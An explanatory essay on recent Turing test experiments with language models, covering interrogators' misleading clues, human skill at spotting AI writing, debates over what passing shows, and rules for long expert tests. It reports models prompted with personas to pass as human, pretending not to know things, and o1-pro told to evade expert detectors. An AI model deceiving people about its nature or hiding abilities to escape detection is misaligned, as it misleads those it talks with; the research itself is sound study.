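Interrogators cited linguistic style more often than anything else when explaining their verdicts. In 2024 it accounted for 43% of reasons, compared with 24% for social and emotional qualities and 10% for knowledge or reasoning. In the 2023 public test, interrogators disagreed on what to look for, calling witnesses machines for being too formal or too informal, and for saying too much or too little. They often cited slang and abbreviations when they mistook a machine for a human, but rarely when they correctly recognised a person. Informality was a poor clue because the models had been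 prompted to be informal.

The Finnish three-party test measures the damage better. Segersven and Henttonen asked interrogators for a verdict and a reason after every question, then sorted the 178 verdicts by the kind of evidence cited. They scored each kind by subtracting the share of wrong verdicts from the share of right ones.

| Evidence cited | Verdicts | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | +0.29 |
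| Memories, feelings, tastes and habits | 73 | +0.14 |
| Contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Linguistic style | 58 | −0.35 |

In 23 of the verdicts, interrogators took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Two of these verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were too unsure to count. Random guessing would get two or fewer right out of 17 about once in 850 attempts, though this assumes independent verdicts and some people gave more than one. Style had been the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games between social groups, because human outsiders struggle to imitate how a community talks. GPT-5.2 wrote colloquial Finnish convincingly, so interrogators who relied on this clue usually chose the wrong witness. The positive score for knowledge of language models is much less certain. It rests on 24 verdicts and just misses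 statistical significance (p = 0.059).

People may also be mistaken about why they decided as they did. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) showed 3,824 Prolific workers a short story with two written answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Each worker made one choice and explained it. The researchers then calculated which features of the text, such as length or typing errors, predicted the choices. The explanations matched these features fairly well for GPT-4's answers, but when the AI was GPT-5, workers who had to find its answer were no better than chance at naming the features that had guided them. The reasons interrogators give in Turing tests are therefore a rough guide to what swayed them.

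The interrogators' comments still help explain ELIZA's successes. One interrogator picked ELIZA because it was sarcastic, and another because an AI would not be "so rude". A third, who was 100% confident, saw a "typical confused person". A fourth noticed that ELIZA wasn't helping, "which AI doesn't know how to do". ELIZA's habit of answering with questions is irritating in small talk and unlike ChatGPT's eager politeness. These interrogators' expectations of how machines behave were accurate for the chatbots they knew. They weren't crediting ELIZA with understanding, so this wasn't the ELIZA effect. Rudeness could also count against a human. One interrogator chose ELIZA over a real person, apparently because the person had been hostile, and commented, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

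### Knowledge, practice and age

Almost all of these interrogators were laypeople, as Turing had wanted. He said in his 1952 broadcast that the jury "should not be expert about machines", and *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) quotes this remark to support using an average interrogator. But some laypeople know more about chatbots than others, and one might expect them to do better.

In the 2023 public test, players who said they knew more about language models were more accurate (p = 0.012), mainly because those who knew nothing did worse than everyone else. This effect did not appear in the 2024 experiment (p = 0.87) or in any of the three-party experiments, including the 15-minute one. How often people used chatbots made no difference to accuracy in any of these studies.

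Practice also seemed to help in 2023, but the raw improvement is misleading because first-time players mostly met Dragon, the most convincing machine, while regulars more often met weaker ones. Comparing results for the same witness avoids this problem. The published figures imply that GPT-4 with the "November" prompt passed 43% of the time in interrogators' first games and about 28% in later ones, while the rate for human witnesses rose from 63% to about 68%. Both changes are consistent with practice helping, but players chose when to stop, and naturally better players may have stayed longer. In the three-party test, Prolific workers improved over their four rounds even without learning whether they had been right (p = 0.03), but students did not improve.

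Older interrogators were less accurate in the 2024 study (p = 0.025). Jones and Bergen suggested that younger people's greater exposure to technology might make them harder to fool. The effect didn't reappear in any of the three-party experiments, and it may have been due to chance. When researchers test five unrelated traits, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, even if none has a real effect.

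None of this rules out a large advantage for real experts. In the 2024 experiment, people rated their own familiarity with language models on a four-point scale, and most had at least some. If the main advantage comes from knowing something rather than nothing, a sample with few complete novices will hardly show it. Each person also gave only one verdict. If the better-informed half of the interrogators had been right 65% of the time and the other half 55%, an experiment with 402 interrogators would miss that difference nearly half the time.

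In the three-party tests, interrogators did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with its persona, so someone who noticed how it differed from the human witness but misread the differences would have scored worse than someone who noticed nothing. Knowledge might help against ELIZA and hurt against GPT-4.5, and the two effects would cancel out in an average. Knowing how a language model works is also a different skill from recognising its writing, and the researchers didn't select interrogators for the second skill, train them in it or pay them for right answers.

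### Students questioning students

In the five-minute three-party games, undergraduates identified the human 61% of the time and Prolific workers 47%, based on totals of the published counts. The undergraduates did better against all six machines.

Jones and Bergen suggest that shared background helped. Students could ask about places to have lunch on campus or the latest slang, which a fellow student would know. Prolific workers had little in common beyond working through the same website. The researchers had anticipated some of this by telling the models that they lived in San Diego and giving them a list of current psychology courses, but that list didn't cover things like where students eat.

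The students were more accurate than the Prolific workers with all but one of the strategies, and some of the largest gaps were in games that included logic, maths or current events. Local knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it should have helped mainly with questions about local matters. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but that can't explain why they did better with the other approaches. They may have paid more attention, or recognised the general manner of someone their own age at their own university, which would help whatever the topic. The student witnesses may also have been more convincing. Exchanging the witnesses between the two groups would help to separate these explanations, which Jones and Bergen leave open.

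Sharing a language and a country did little to help the Finns. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that an interrogator needs both inside knowledge of a community and a realistic idea of what current AI can do. An earlier test among rock climbers, which they also describe, suggests how inside knowledge can help. The model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

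### People who can spot AI writing

Better evidence that some people are good at detecting AI text comes from written articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first paid five freelancers to judge whether each of 60 short non-fiction articles was written by AI. Half were by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers performed at about chance level, but the fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all did well.

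On those 60 articles, the five experienced readers caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The other four caught 57% but also flagged about 52% of the human articles, so they could barely tell the difference. Yet they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. All four either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, which may be why asking people about their general chatbot use has revealed so little in Turing tests.

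The experienced readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles, which included text from other models and text that the researchers had disguised. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once, although they had no special training or feedback. But a Turing test usually relies on one interrogator at a time, and individually the five readers were right about 91% of the time on average, with the weakest at 79%.

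The weakest reader's mistakes are the most relevant to the Turing test. This reader did very well until OpenAI's o1-pro began writing the articles, then caught only five of 30. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues that the experts were known to use, the same reader caught none, while the other four still caught at least 87%. The weakest reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human, much as interrogators did with the casual personas.

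Expertise in a subject doesn't always help people recognise AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. In other studies, professional coaches often couldn't identify AI-written training plans, and spinal surgeons couldn't tell whether a person or AI had written applications for surgical fellowships. A psychologist or computer scientist with no experience of how chatbots write may therefore be no better than anyone else at exposing one.

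People can learn at least some of the skill. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and chose the human one. Some participants, selected at random, learned the right answer after every choice. They became more accurate and better at judging when they were likely to be wrong. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the practice effect on the public site. Many participants started with false ideas about AI writing, including that it would be stiff, and feedback helped correct those ideas.

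### From articles to live chat

The skill can go out of date. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and readers in their study relied heavily on length to tell them apart. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer, but many readers still relied on length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become better clues. Accuracy fell from roughly 75% to 65% when readers had to find the AI's answer, and from roughly 70% to 55% when they had to find the human's. Frequent chatbot users had adjusted to the new clues, but only when the task was to find GPT-5's answer. Frequent use brought no advantage in the other three comparisons.

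Live chat gives a skilled reader fewer clues than an article does. Russell and colleagues used articles of up to 1,000 words, long enough for a word that AI overuses or a formulaic ending to appear. The persona prompt in the three-party tests asked for most replies to be under five words, so a witness who answered four questions might write about twenty words in all. Many of the experts' clues, such as invented quotations and tidy conclusions, would never come up. The articles also imitated professional journalism, in which errors are rare, whereas people expect errors in chat and the prompts led the models to make them. Russell and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of writing, such as social media posts.

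Some of the skill probably carries over. Four of the five experts could still recognize AI text that had been disguised using their own list of clues. GPTZero's success with the three-party transcripts also shows that even short, slangy messages contain signs of machine authorship, although a person may not be able to see them. And an interrogator, unlike a reader of articles, can ask for something revealing. A 300-character limit on messages rules out asking for an essay, but a longer game leaves room for many short questions.

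The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain. The article results make it likely that some people would be much better than the average Prolific worker at identifying a model without a persona, whose style is closer to the AI writing they know. They give less reason to expect the same people to identify GPT-4.5 when it plays a laconic 19-year-old. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, rewarding accurate verdicts and letting interrogators practise with feedback. The article results suggest that people who edit AI-written text every day would be a better first choice than either kind of expert.

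## What passing shows about intelligence

In the three-party test, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in nearly three out of four games. Concluding that GPT-4.5 is intelligent means inferring what the machine is from how people judged it. Turing thought this inference reasonable. His critics reject it for several reasons, some of which the experiments support much better than others.

### The argument from equal treatment

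Turing defended the step in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it really felt. Turing answered that nobody can check this from outside. By Jefferson's standard, the only way to be certain that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, people judge one another by what they say and do, and follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". It is arbitrary to accept a person's answers as evidence of thought but reject a machine's answers when they are just as good.

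To show what sort of answers he meant, Turing imagined an oral exam on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one.

Conversations in the experiments had much less substance, with very short replies and few questions about knowledge or reasoning. Someone who gets a reply like "not much, u?" from a stranger assumes that the stranger has a mind mainly because they believe a human typed it and already know that humans think. A transcript of such replies would be poor evidence of thought whoever wrote it, so judging GPT-4.5 by the same standard as a human witness gives little reason to conclude that it thinks.

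The argument also assumes that nobody can tell the two sets of answers apart, which depends on who is judging. GPTZero picked out the human from the three-party transcripts far more often than the original interrogators had. Turing could fairly reply that how predictably a witness writes has nothing to do with thinking, but he would then have to say which differences do matter, and the test was supposed to make that unnecessary.

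### Gullible interrogators

The AI researchers Hayes and Ford had already turned this difficulty into a general objection in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). If a machine passes reliably, either it is intelligent or the interrogator wasn't clever enough to ask the questions that would show it isn't. Deciding between the two requires knowing which questions would show that, and this reopens the dispute about intelligence that Turing wanted to avoid.

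No one can complete the list of questions that would expose an impostor. Hayes and Ford illustrated this with Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman. Linguists had found that American women used a wider range of colour words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where men just said red. An interrogator who knew this would listen for it, a good impostor would have to learn it, and researchers would keep finding more such differences.

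Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, was blunter. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, written after the preprint on GPT-4.5 appeared in 2025, he called the Turing test "a test of human gullibility" and compared the persona prompt with Eugene Goostman's evasions. He also wrote that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. That is overstated, because ELIZA's lead over GPT-4o was small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-4.5 scored higher than ELIZA even without a persona.

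Gullibility was also a main theme of the Royal Society's October 2025 meeting in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the audience that Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings", according to Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled Weizenbaum's shock that a few minutes with ELIZA could produce delusions in normal people. Sarah Dillon of Cambridge University counted seven imitation games in Turing's paper. In her view, passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

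The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, described the judgment of the speakers at the meeting as fairly unanimous. An attendee who blogs as malm noted in *75 Years of the Turing Test* that few of the speakers came from industry, which makes their agreement less impressive. Panellists broadly agreed that language models had probably passed the test in superficial, text-based terms, so the dispute at the meeting was about what passing means. Outside the meeting, the blog post *Why I still think Turing’s insight matters* (2025) accepted some of the criticism in Nature's coverage but called it a mistake to dismiss Turing's whole idea.

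The speakers confused the ELIZA effect, which is a mistake about what a known program understands, with the mistake interrogators sometimes make in a Turing test about which witness is the program. Someone who confides in ChatGPT may misjudge what it understands while knowing that it is a program. An interrogator who picked GPT-4.5 as the human didn't know it was the program, and assumed only that it understood as much as any stranger would. Stories about people who befriend chatbots are therefore weak evidence about the test.

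Simple credulity doesn't explain the results either. Interrogators in the 2024 experiment took a third of the real people for machines. In a three-party test, trusting both witnesses gives the machine no advantage. ELIZA lost more than three-quarters of its games, though it should have gained the most from gullible interrogators. Interrogators erred because they relied on poor clues, mainly style, and seldom asked questions that required reasoning. This supports Hayes and Ford's point about telling questions better than it supports Marcus's label.

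### Fluency without thought

In Science, Melanie Mitchell doubts that conversing well is a sign of thinking well, an objection that would apply even if interrogators were excellent judges of conversation. She draws on research by the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others, who have found that the brain networks for producing and understanding language are largely separate from those for reasoning and common sense. In brain scans, the language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all when people do sums or solve logic problems. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess.

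The stroke patients show that people can think without language, but the objection depends on the reverse, that language is possible without thought. Earlier language models are better evidence of that, since they wrote fluent paragraphs but failed at simple sums and common-sense questions. A machine also need not be organised like a brain, so the separation of language and thought in people doesn't settle whether a network that learns from text uses reasoning to produce its fluent answers.

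The results of the three-party test fit Mitchell's view quite well. The persona changed GPT-4.5's manner but not its knowledge or reasoning ability, and without it the model lost most of its games. Interrogators often cited style, and another 23% of their reasons concerned the course of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Jones and Bergen had concluded from the earlier GPT-4 study that style and social and emotional qualities matter more for passing than intelligence in the traditional sense.

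The objection is weaker for harder questions, because at some point talking well about a problem requires being able to solve it. Fluency is enough to chat about somebody's weekend, but a witness would need more than that to answer Turing's questions about the sonnet.

### Hiding ability

In the three-party test, interrogators' verdicts were most accurate when based on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness did not know. One interrogator explained a verdict by saying that the witness hadn't known "something that any AI should know". Jones and Bergen observe that a modern language model must therefore pretend not to know things that most people don't know. GPT-4's persona had let it avoid long multiplication in 2024, and ChatGPT-4 had failed Restrepo Echavarría's test because it seemed cleverer than the human.

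A measure of intelligence ought to rise as a machine becomes more capable. A machine's win rate in the Turing test rises only until it converses about as well as an ordinary person, then falls unless the machine hides its extra ability. The human witnesses' results are also evidence that win rate doesn't measure intelligence. They lost most of their games against GPT-4.5, which had been told to use slang, but nobody would infer that they were less intelligent than the chatbot.

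The win rate is better understood as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. This reading fits the data best because it doesn't require inferring anything about the machine's mind from the interrogator's verdict. It applies only to the short text conversations between strangers that the experiments covered, and a machine that can replace a stranger for 15 minutes may not be able to replace a colleague.

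Seeming humanlike in conversation also doesn't show how a machine works. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the processes it uses to solve it and the physical parts that carry out those processes. A machine can resemble a person in one of these respects and differ completely in the others.

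Hayes and Ford thought that imitation was the wrong goal for AI. To win, a machine must conceal its inhuman talents and make its human rival look mechanical, so its builders end up with "an artificial con artist". They compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Engineers learned to fly once they stopped copying birds and worked separately on lift, power and control, and no aircraft could pass a Turing test for flight. The analogy is imperfect because intelligence has no sign as plain as an aeroplane being in the air, which is partly why Turing resorted to a comparison with people.

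Pretending convincingly to know only what an ordinary person knows takes some understanding of ordinary people, so a machine that worked out the pretence for itself would be showing real social skill. Gonçalves (*Passed the Turing Test*, 2024) believes that Turing wanted a machine to acquire human fallibility in this way, as a by-product of learning and without special coaching. In 1951 Turing described the alternative, in which a machine's makers arrange its education so that it automatically builds up a structure they have already planned. He called this a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as having a man inside the machine.

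Gonçalves argues that language models have passed the test in the sense Turing cared about, because they learn from experience and nobody writes their answers in advance. He regards the test as a thought experiment, so his case doesn't depend on win rates, though they do complicate it. GPT-4.5 beat its human rivals only when its prompt coached it to be introverted and use slang. GPT-5.2, which wrote its own persona for the Finnish test, came closer to what Turing seems to have wanted, but the evidence is only 36 games.

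### Stronger evidence than a pass

Four professors at UC San Diego argued in Nature in February 2026 that current AI models already have human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Among the signs, they included GPT-4.5 being judged human 73% of the time in a Turing test. One of the four, Leon Bergen, is a different person from Benjamin Bergen, who co-wrote the Turing test studies.

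Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, explains that they take general intelligence to require competence in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either. They also don't require a human way of working or a body, and they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer the complaint that models make things up by noting that people have false memories.

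Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, called the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier calls for revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They conclude that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that current models have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do.

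On this account the Turing test is the weakest part of the evidence, and the conclusion hardly depends on it. A mathematician can check a proof, and an engineer can run a program, without caring whether its author seems human. Checks like these show that current models are very good at mathematics and software, so dismissing the Turing test gives no reason to doubt those abilities. If a witness solved an olympiad problem during a five-minute chat, the interrogator would probably take it for a machine.

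Whether such abilities amount to general intelligence depends partly on what the term means. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog's reply to the article, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Many people reserve the second term for something more demanding, such as a system that could do most paid work, so a reader can accept the claim about general intelligence without accepting the one about artificial general intelligence.

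### What goes on inside

Some philosophers hold that no behaviour, not even solving olympiad mathematics problems, would be enough to show intelligence. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had written out every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and sends the next line. It answers as well as its programmers would, but all the intelligence is theirs. If Block is right, two systems can behave identically even though only one of them thinks, so thinking depends partly on how a system produces its answers. The title of *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (2025) suggests that ordinary people care about this too.

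The usual reply is that the table would be too large to store. If an interrogator had only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, the table would need about a trillion replies to cover four questions and 10³³ to cover the eleven that a 15-minute game allowed. Real interrogators have far more to choose from. Gonçalves cites Stuart Shieber's calculation that even a machine with the information capacity of the entire known universe could keep up a conversation from memory alone for less than a minute.

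Block's machine is still logically possible, so behaviour is never strict proof of thought. But nobody could build it, and a machine that holds a free conversation in the real world must be doing something other than looking up its replies. LLaMa-3.1-405B's weights take up about 800 gigabytes in a common format, while a trillion replies of 30 characters each would take up 30,000 gigabytes. This reply to Block doesn't establish much, however, because ELIZA isn't a lookup table either.

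John Searle directed his 1980 Chinese Room argument at computer programs in general. In it, a woman who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. People outside pass in questions, and she follows the rules to write answers that read like a native speaker's, without understanding a word of the exchange. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing she lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

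Many of his opponents reply that the woman is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that she could memorise the rules and work in her head, and she still wouldn't know what the characters meant. His opponents say that her head would then contain a second system, whose understanding she doesn't share. Others would put the program in a robot, so that its words are connected with things it sees and handles. Searle thought that cameras would only give it more symbols.

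Block's and Searle's arguments don't depend on how well a machine scores. If they are right, passing a year-long test with expert judges would no more prove a machine intelligent than GPT-4.5's passing a five-minute test did, so their arguments are no reason to prefer a longer test.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, made a related objection to the Nature article. Chen and colleagues compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, but in his view only the human mind is one. Engineers designed the models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and he thinks this known mechanism explains what the models do without reference to understanding. To establish general intelligence, he argues, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

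No machine could meet that condition, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. By the same rule, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. The known mechanism also may not explain much. Anyone can trace ELIZA's replies to particular rules and see that they involve no understanding, but nobody can yet do the same for a language model's solution to a hard problem. Leon Bergen told Johnson that the builders of these systems "do not understand why we were successful".

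### Two kinds of judge

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) rejects the argument from mechanism, which holds that a language model isn't intelligent because it only predicts the next word. The model does predict the next word, but that description doesn't rule out others, just as Rapaport can be firing neurons and also writing an essay.

Rapaport separates three questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether language models have passed the Turing test, which has no single answer because there are many such tests with different rules. The second is whether they passed in the right way, which does not matter to a judge who sees only the output. The third is whether they are intelligent, which depends on who is judging. A "credulous" judge has a friendly conversation and treats the machine like a person, while an "incredulous" judge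 is an expert who probes hard for particular features of intelligence and finds some missing. Rapaport concludes that the test was only ever about how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, not about what intelligence is. He advises being sceptical of what language models write, and of what people write as well.

This explains how both camps can claim Turing's support, but the incredulous judge's standard has problems. Rapaport lists 18 requirements, including memory, planning, acting without a prompt and caring about truth. He warns that models gain abilities almost daily, and his list quickly became dated, since current models plan and carry out long software tasks as agents. Some of his complaints also concern the mechanism, which he had called irrelevant. He grants that models seem to draw inferences and revise their beliefs, but faults them for lacking separate modules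 to do so, and no judge could detect that lack from the output.

Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to find it, but most of them were laypeople who asked about the witness's day. Fooling them is a greater achievement than winning the trust of people who weren't looking for a machine, but a much smaller one than satisfying Rapaport's experts.

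## The case for long tests by adversarial experts

Two different proposals would replace lay interrogators with experts. One keeps the Turing test but gives skilled interrogators hours instead of minutes. The other doesn't require the machine to pass as human, and has experts look for things it can't do. Critics of the GPT-4 result often want both, but a machine could pass one test and fail the other.

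### A bet due in 2029

The best-known rules for a hard Turing test come from *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the terms of the bet. Three interrogators each exchange text messages with four witnesses: one computer and three people they don't know. Each interrogator spends two hours with each witness, or eight hours in total. The witnesses may invent their life stories. Each interrogator then judges whether each witness is human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer passes if at least two of the three interrogators call it human and its median rank equals or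 beats that of at least two of the three people.

A two-hour test differs in kind from a short one because a machine would have to keep an invented life story consistent through many more questions. Interrogators in the 15-minute games asked each witness about eleven questions, and at that pace they could ask nearly 90 in two hours.

But the interrogators don't have to be experts. A three-member committee chooses them. Kurzweil and Kapor each supply one member, and those two choose the third. The terms also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. Read strictly, this definition stops an interrogator from running the answers through a detector such as GPTZero.

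A session consists of at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes, but the terms don't specify how many the computer must win, which is their one serious gap. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he pays for them, though the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not hold more than two. If a single successful trial is enough, a weak machine has several chances to pass by luck.

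In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer would have to communicate at least as competently as a person. The terms of the bet don't quite require that, since interrogators only have to take the computer for a person, and people vary a good deal in how competently they write.

### Long, informed and adversarial

The forecasting site Metaculus has a stricter version called the "long, informed, adversarial Turing test". The table compares the two sets of rules.

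| | Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each witness | At least two consecutive hours |
| Interrogators | Three, with no required expertise | Experts on current AI and how it fails |
| Human witnesses | Three strangers, who try to respond in a human way | Experts on current AI and how it fails, who try to prove they are human |
| Pass mark | Two of three interrogators call the machine human, and its median rank matches or beats that of two of the three people | At least half the interrogators rate the machine more human than at least 20% of the people |

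Every experiment so far has used unprepared human witnesses, a weakness the Metaculus test would address. Its witnesses would know how chatbots write and do their best to sound different, and everyone involved would understand that their job is to make the machine lose.

The pass mark is much more lenient than the rest of the rules. With five human witnesses, the machine passes if at least half the interrogators pick one of the people as the most likely machine. A machine that seemed exactly as human as the people would be picked only one time in six, so a machine could seem clearly less human than they do and still pass. In the signal detection model, a machine that only just passed would lose about 79% of direct comparisons with one person. ELIZA lost 77% of its five-minute games against people when laypeople asked the questions. The difficulty of this test comes almost entirely from who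 asks the questions and for how long.

In October 2025, the 175 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) estimated 10 May 2029. On the same site, the 525 who had answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question about Kurzweil's bet, gave him an 85% chance of winning. The gap makes sense, because the bet doesn't require experts and has a final session scheduled for 2029. The first question can't resolve until someone organises a suitable test and publishes the result, so a late date may partly reflect doubt that anyone will do so.

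Other forecasters are far less confident. In May 2026, Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money market that refers traders to both sets of rules, showed an expected year of 2046. An expected year is an average, so a minority betting on very late dates can pull it well past the year most traders think likely. Even so, the two groups' forecasts are 17 years apart, so they provide little guidance.

### Nobody seems to have held one

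Melanie Mitchell criticised the GPT-4 result in August 2024 and wrote that no machine had passed a test of this kind. That still appears to be true, but mainly because nobody has published a test that meets either set of rules, so it is not evidence that current models would fail.

Some experiments meet one or two of the conditions. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, but the interrogators were laypeople who typically asked five questions. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) used rock climbing as its subject, which suits climbers but not necessarily people who know AI. An earlier test of GPT-4-Turbo had no time limit, but that model is long out of date.

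Wellyanto and colleagues made their game adversarial by attaching a $10 prize to each round among human players. If the interrogator identified the real target, the two of them split the prize. If not, the impersonator took it all. Anyone who won no rounds got nothing. Most Turing test experiments have paid a flat fee or given course credit, which rewards people for taking part regardless of how well they play.

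People may not use extra time. When the same researchers tried 20-minute rounds, interrogators consistently made up their minds within ten minutes. A two-hour test would need interrogators with a plan for the second hour, such as returning to an earlier answer or teaching the witness something new and checking later whether it had understood.

"Informed" in the Metaculus question means knowledgeable about AI, but an ideal interrogator would also share the background the witness claims to have. A shared background alone wasn't enough in the Finnish test, although Segersven and Henttonen had good reason to expect it to be. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to imitate majority Finns.

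### How many interrogators are enough

The verdict of three interrogators is unreliable unless the interviews are very revealing. If each independently judges a witness human with probability *p*, the chance that at least two do so is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The table gives this chance for several values of *p*, along with the chance that at least 13 of 25 interrogators judge the witness human.

| Chance that one interrogator says "human" | Passes with 3 interrogators | Passes with 25 interrogators |
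|---|---|---|
| 67% (people in the 2024 experiment) | 75% | 96% |
| 54% (GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment) | 56% | 66% |
| 40% | 35% | 15% |
| 10% | 3% | Almost never |

With three interrogators, a real person in the computer's place would fail a quarter of the time, and a machine that seems human to only 40% of interrogators would pass in more than a third of trials. Repeated trials help only if the rules specify how to count them. At its rate, GPT-4 would have a 91% chance of winning at least one trial out of three but only an 18% chance of winning all three. These figures cover only the human-or-machine vote, so the bet's ranking rule would lower the chances of passing.

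Adding interrogators fixes some of these problems. With 25, the person nearly always passes and the 40% machine usually fails. But GPT-4 passes more often than before, because interrogators judge it human more than half the time and a larger panel is therefore more likely to give it a majority. To separate a machine at 54% from a person at 67%, organisers would need a pass mark of about 61% and about 150 interrogators. Even then, the panel would wrongly pass the machine or fail the person about one time in twenty.

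All these rates, however, come from five-minute conversations. If real people passed a two-hour interview with an expert 95% of the time and machines only 10%, a panel of three experts deciding by majority would pass 99% of the people and 3% of the machines. A small panel is reasonable if long interviews make the answer obvious, but nobody has shown that they do. The organisers could check by first running the test with human witnesses and last year's chatbots.

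The calculation also assumes that the interrogators' errors are independent. Three experts who all treat slang as a sign of a human would probably make the same mistake, so their agreement would provide little more evidence than a single verdict. A committee choosing a small panel would do better to pick people who look for different things.

### Dropping the imitation

Even a perfect version of this test would reward a machine for hiding what it can do. Experts might also keep recognising AI by some quirk of wording long after it had become better than people at most jobs. The date a machine passes is therefore a poor guide to when AI will transform the economy or become dangerous.

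Gary Marcus used a similar complaint to argue for dropping imitation altogether. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that programs win Turing tests by deceiving, usually by avoiding the question. After Eugene Goostman's success in 2014, he proposed asking a program to watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character did something. A program that dodged those questions would get no marks.

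Marcus then joined the AI researchers Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso to look for a single replacement for the Turing test. They soon decided on several tests, because they thought no single test could measure intelligence, just as no single event measures athletic ability. According to Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon*, they gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, and many of them wanted to retire Turing's test.

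One of the proposed events would use Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns can be understood only with common sense. In Marcus's example, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the machine has to work out that "it" is the table. Other events would set machines school science exams or have a robot build something from written and spoken instructions and explain what it had done. IBM researchers proposed a set of tasks, such as summarising a recording and translating speech, with computers doing the scoring to keep human bias out. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, also argued for moving beyond human judges.

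The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the cognitive scientist Marco Ragni proposed a three-step examination, described in Communications of the ACM. Examiners would test a program's reasoning, ask it to explain how it reasons, and then inspect its code. The last step would work well for ELIZA but not for a language model, which has no readable rules to inspect.

### Tests that wear out

Fixed tests of ability don't stay hard for long. In 2016, four systems attempted 60 Winograd schemas, and the best got 58% right, short of the 90% that researchers had set as the passing score. Marcus thought machines were far from having the common sense the test required, but language models scored above 90% within a few years. People kept arguing about whether the models understood what they read.

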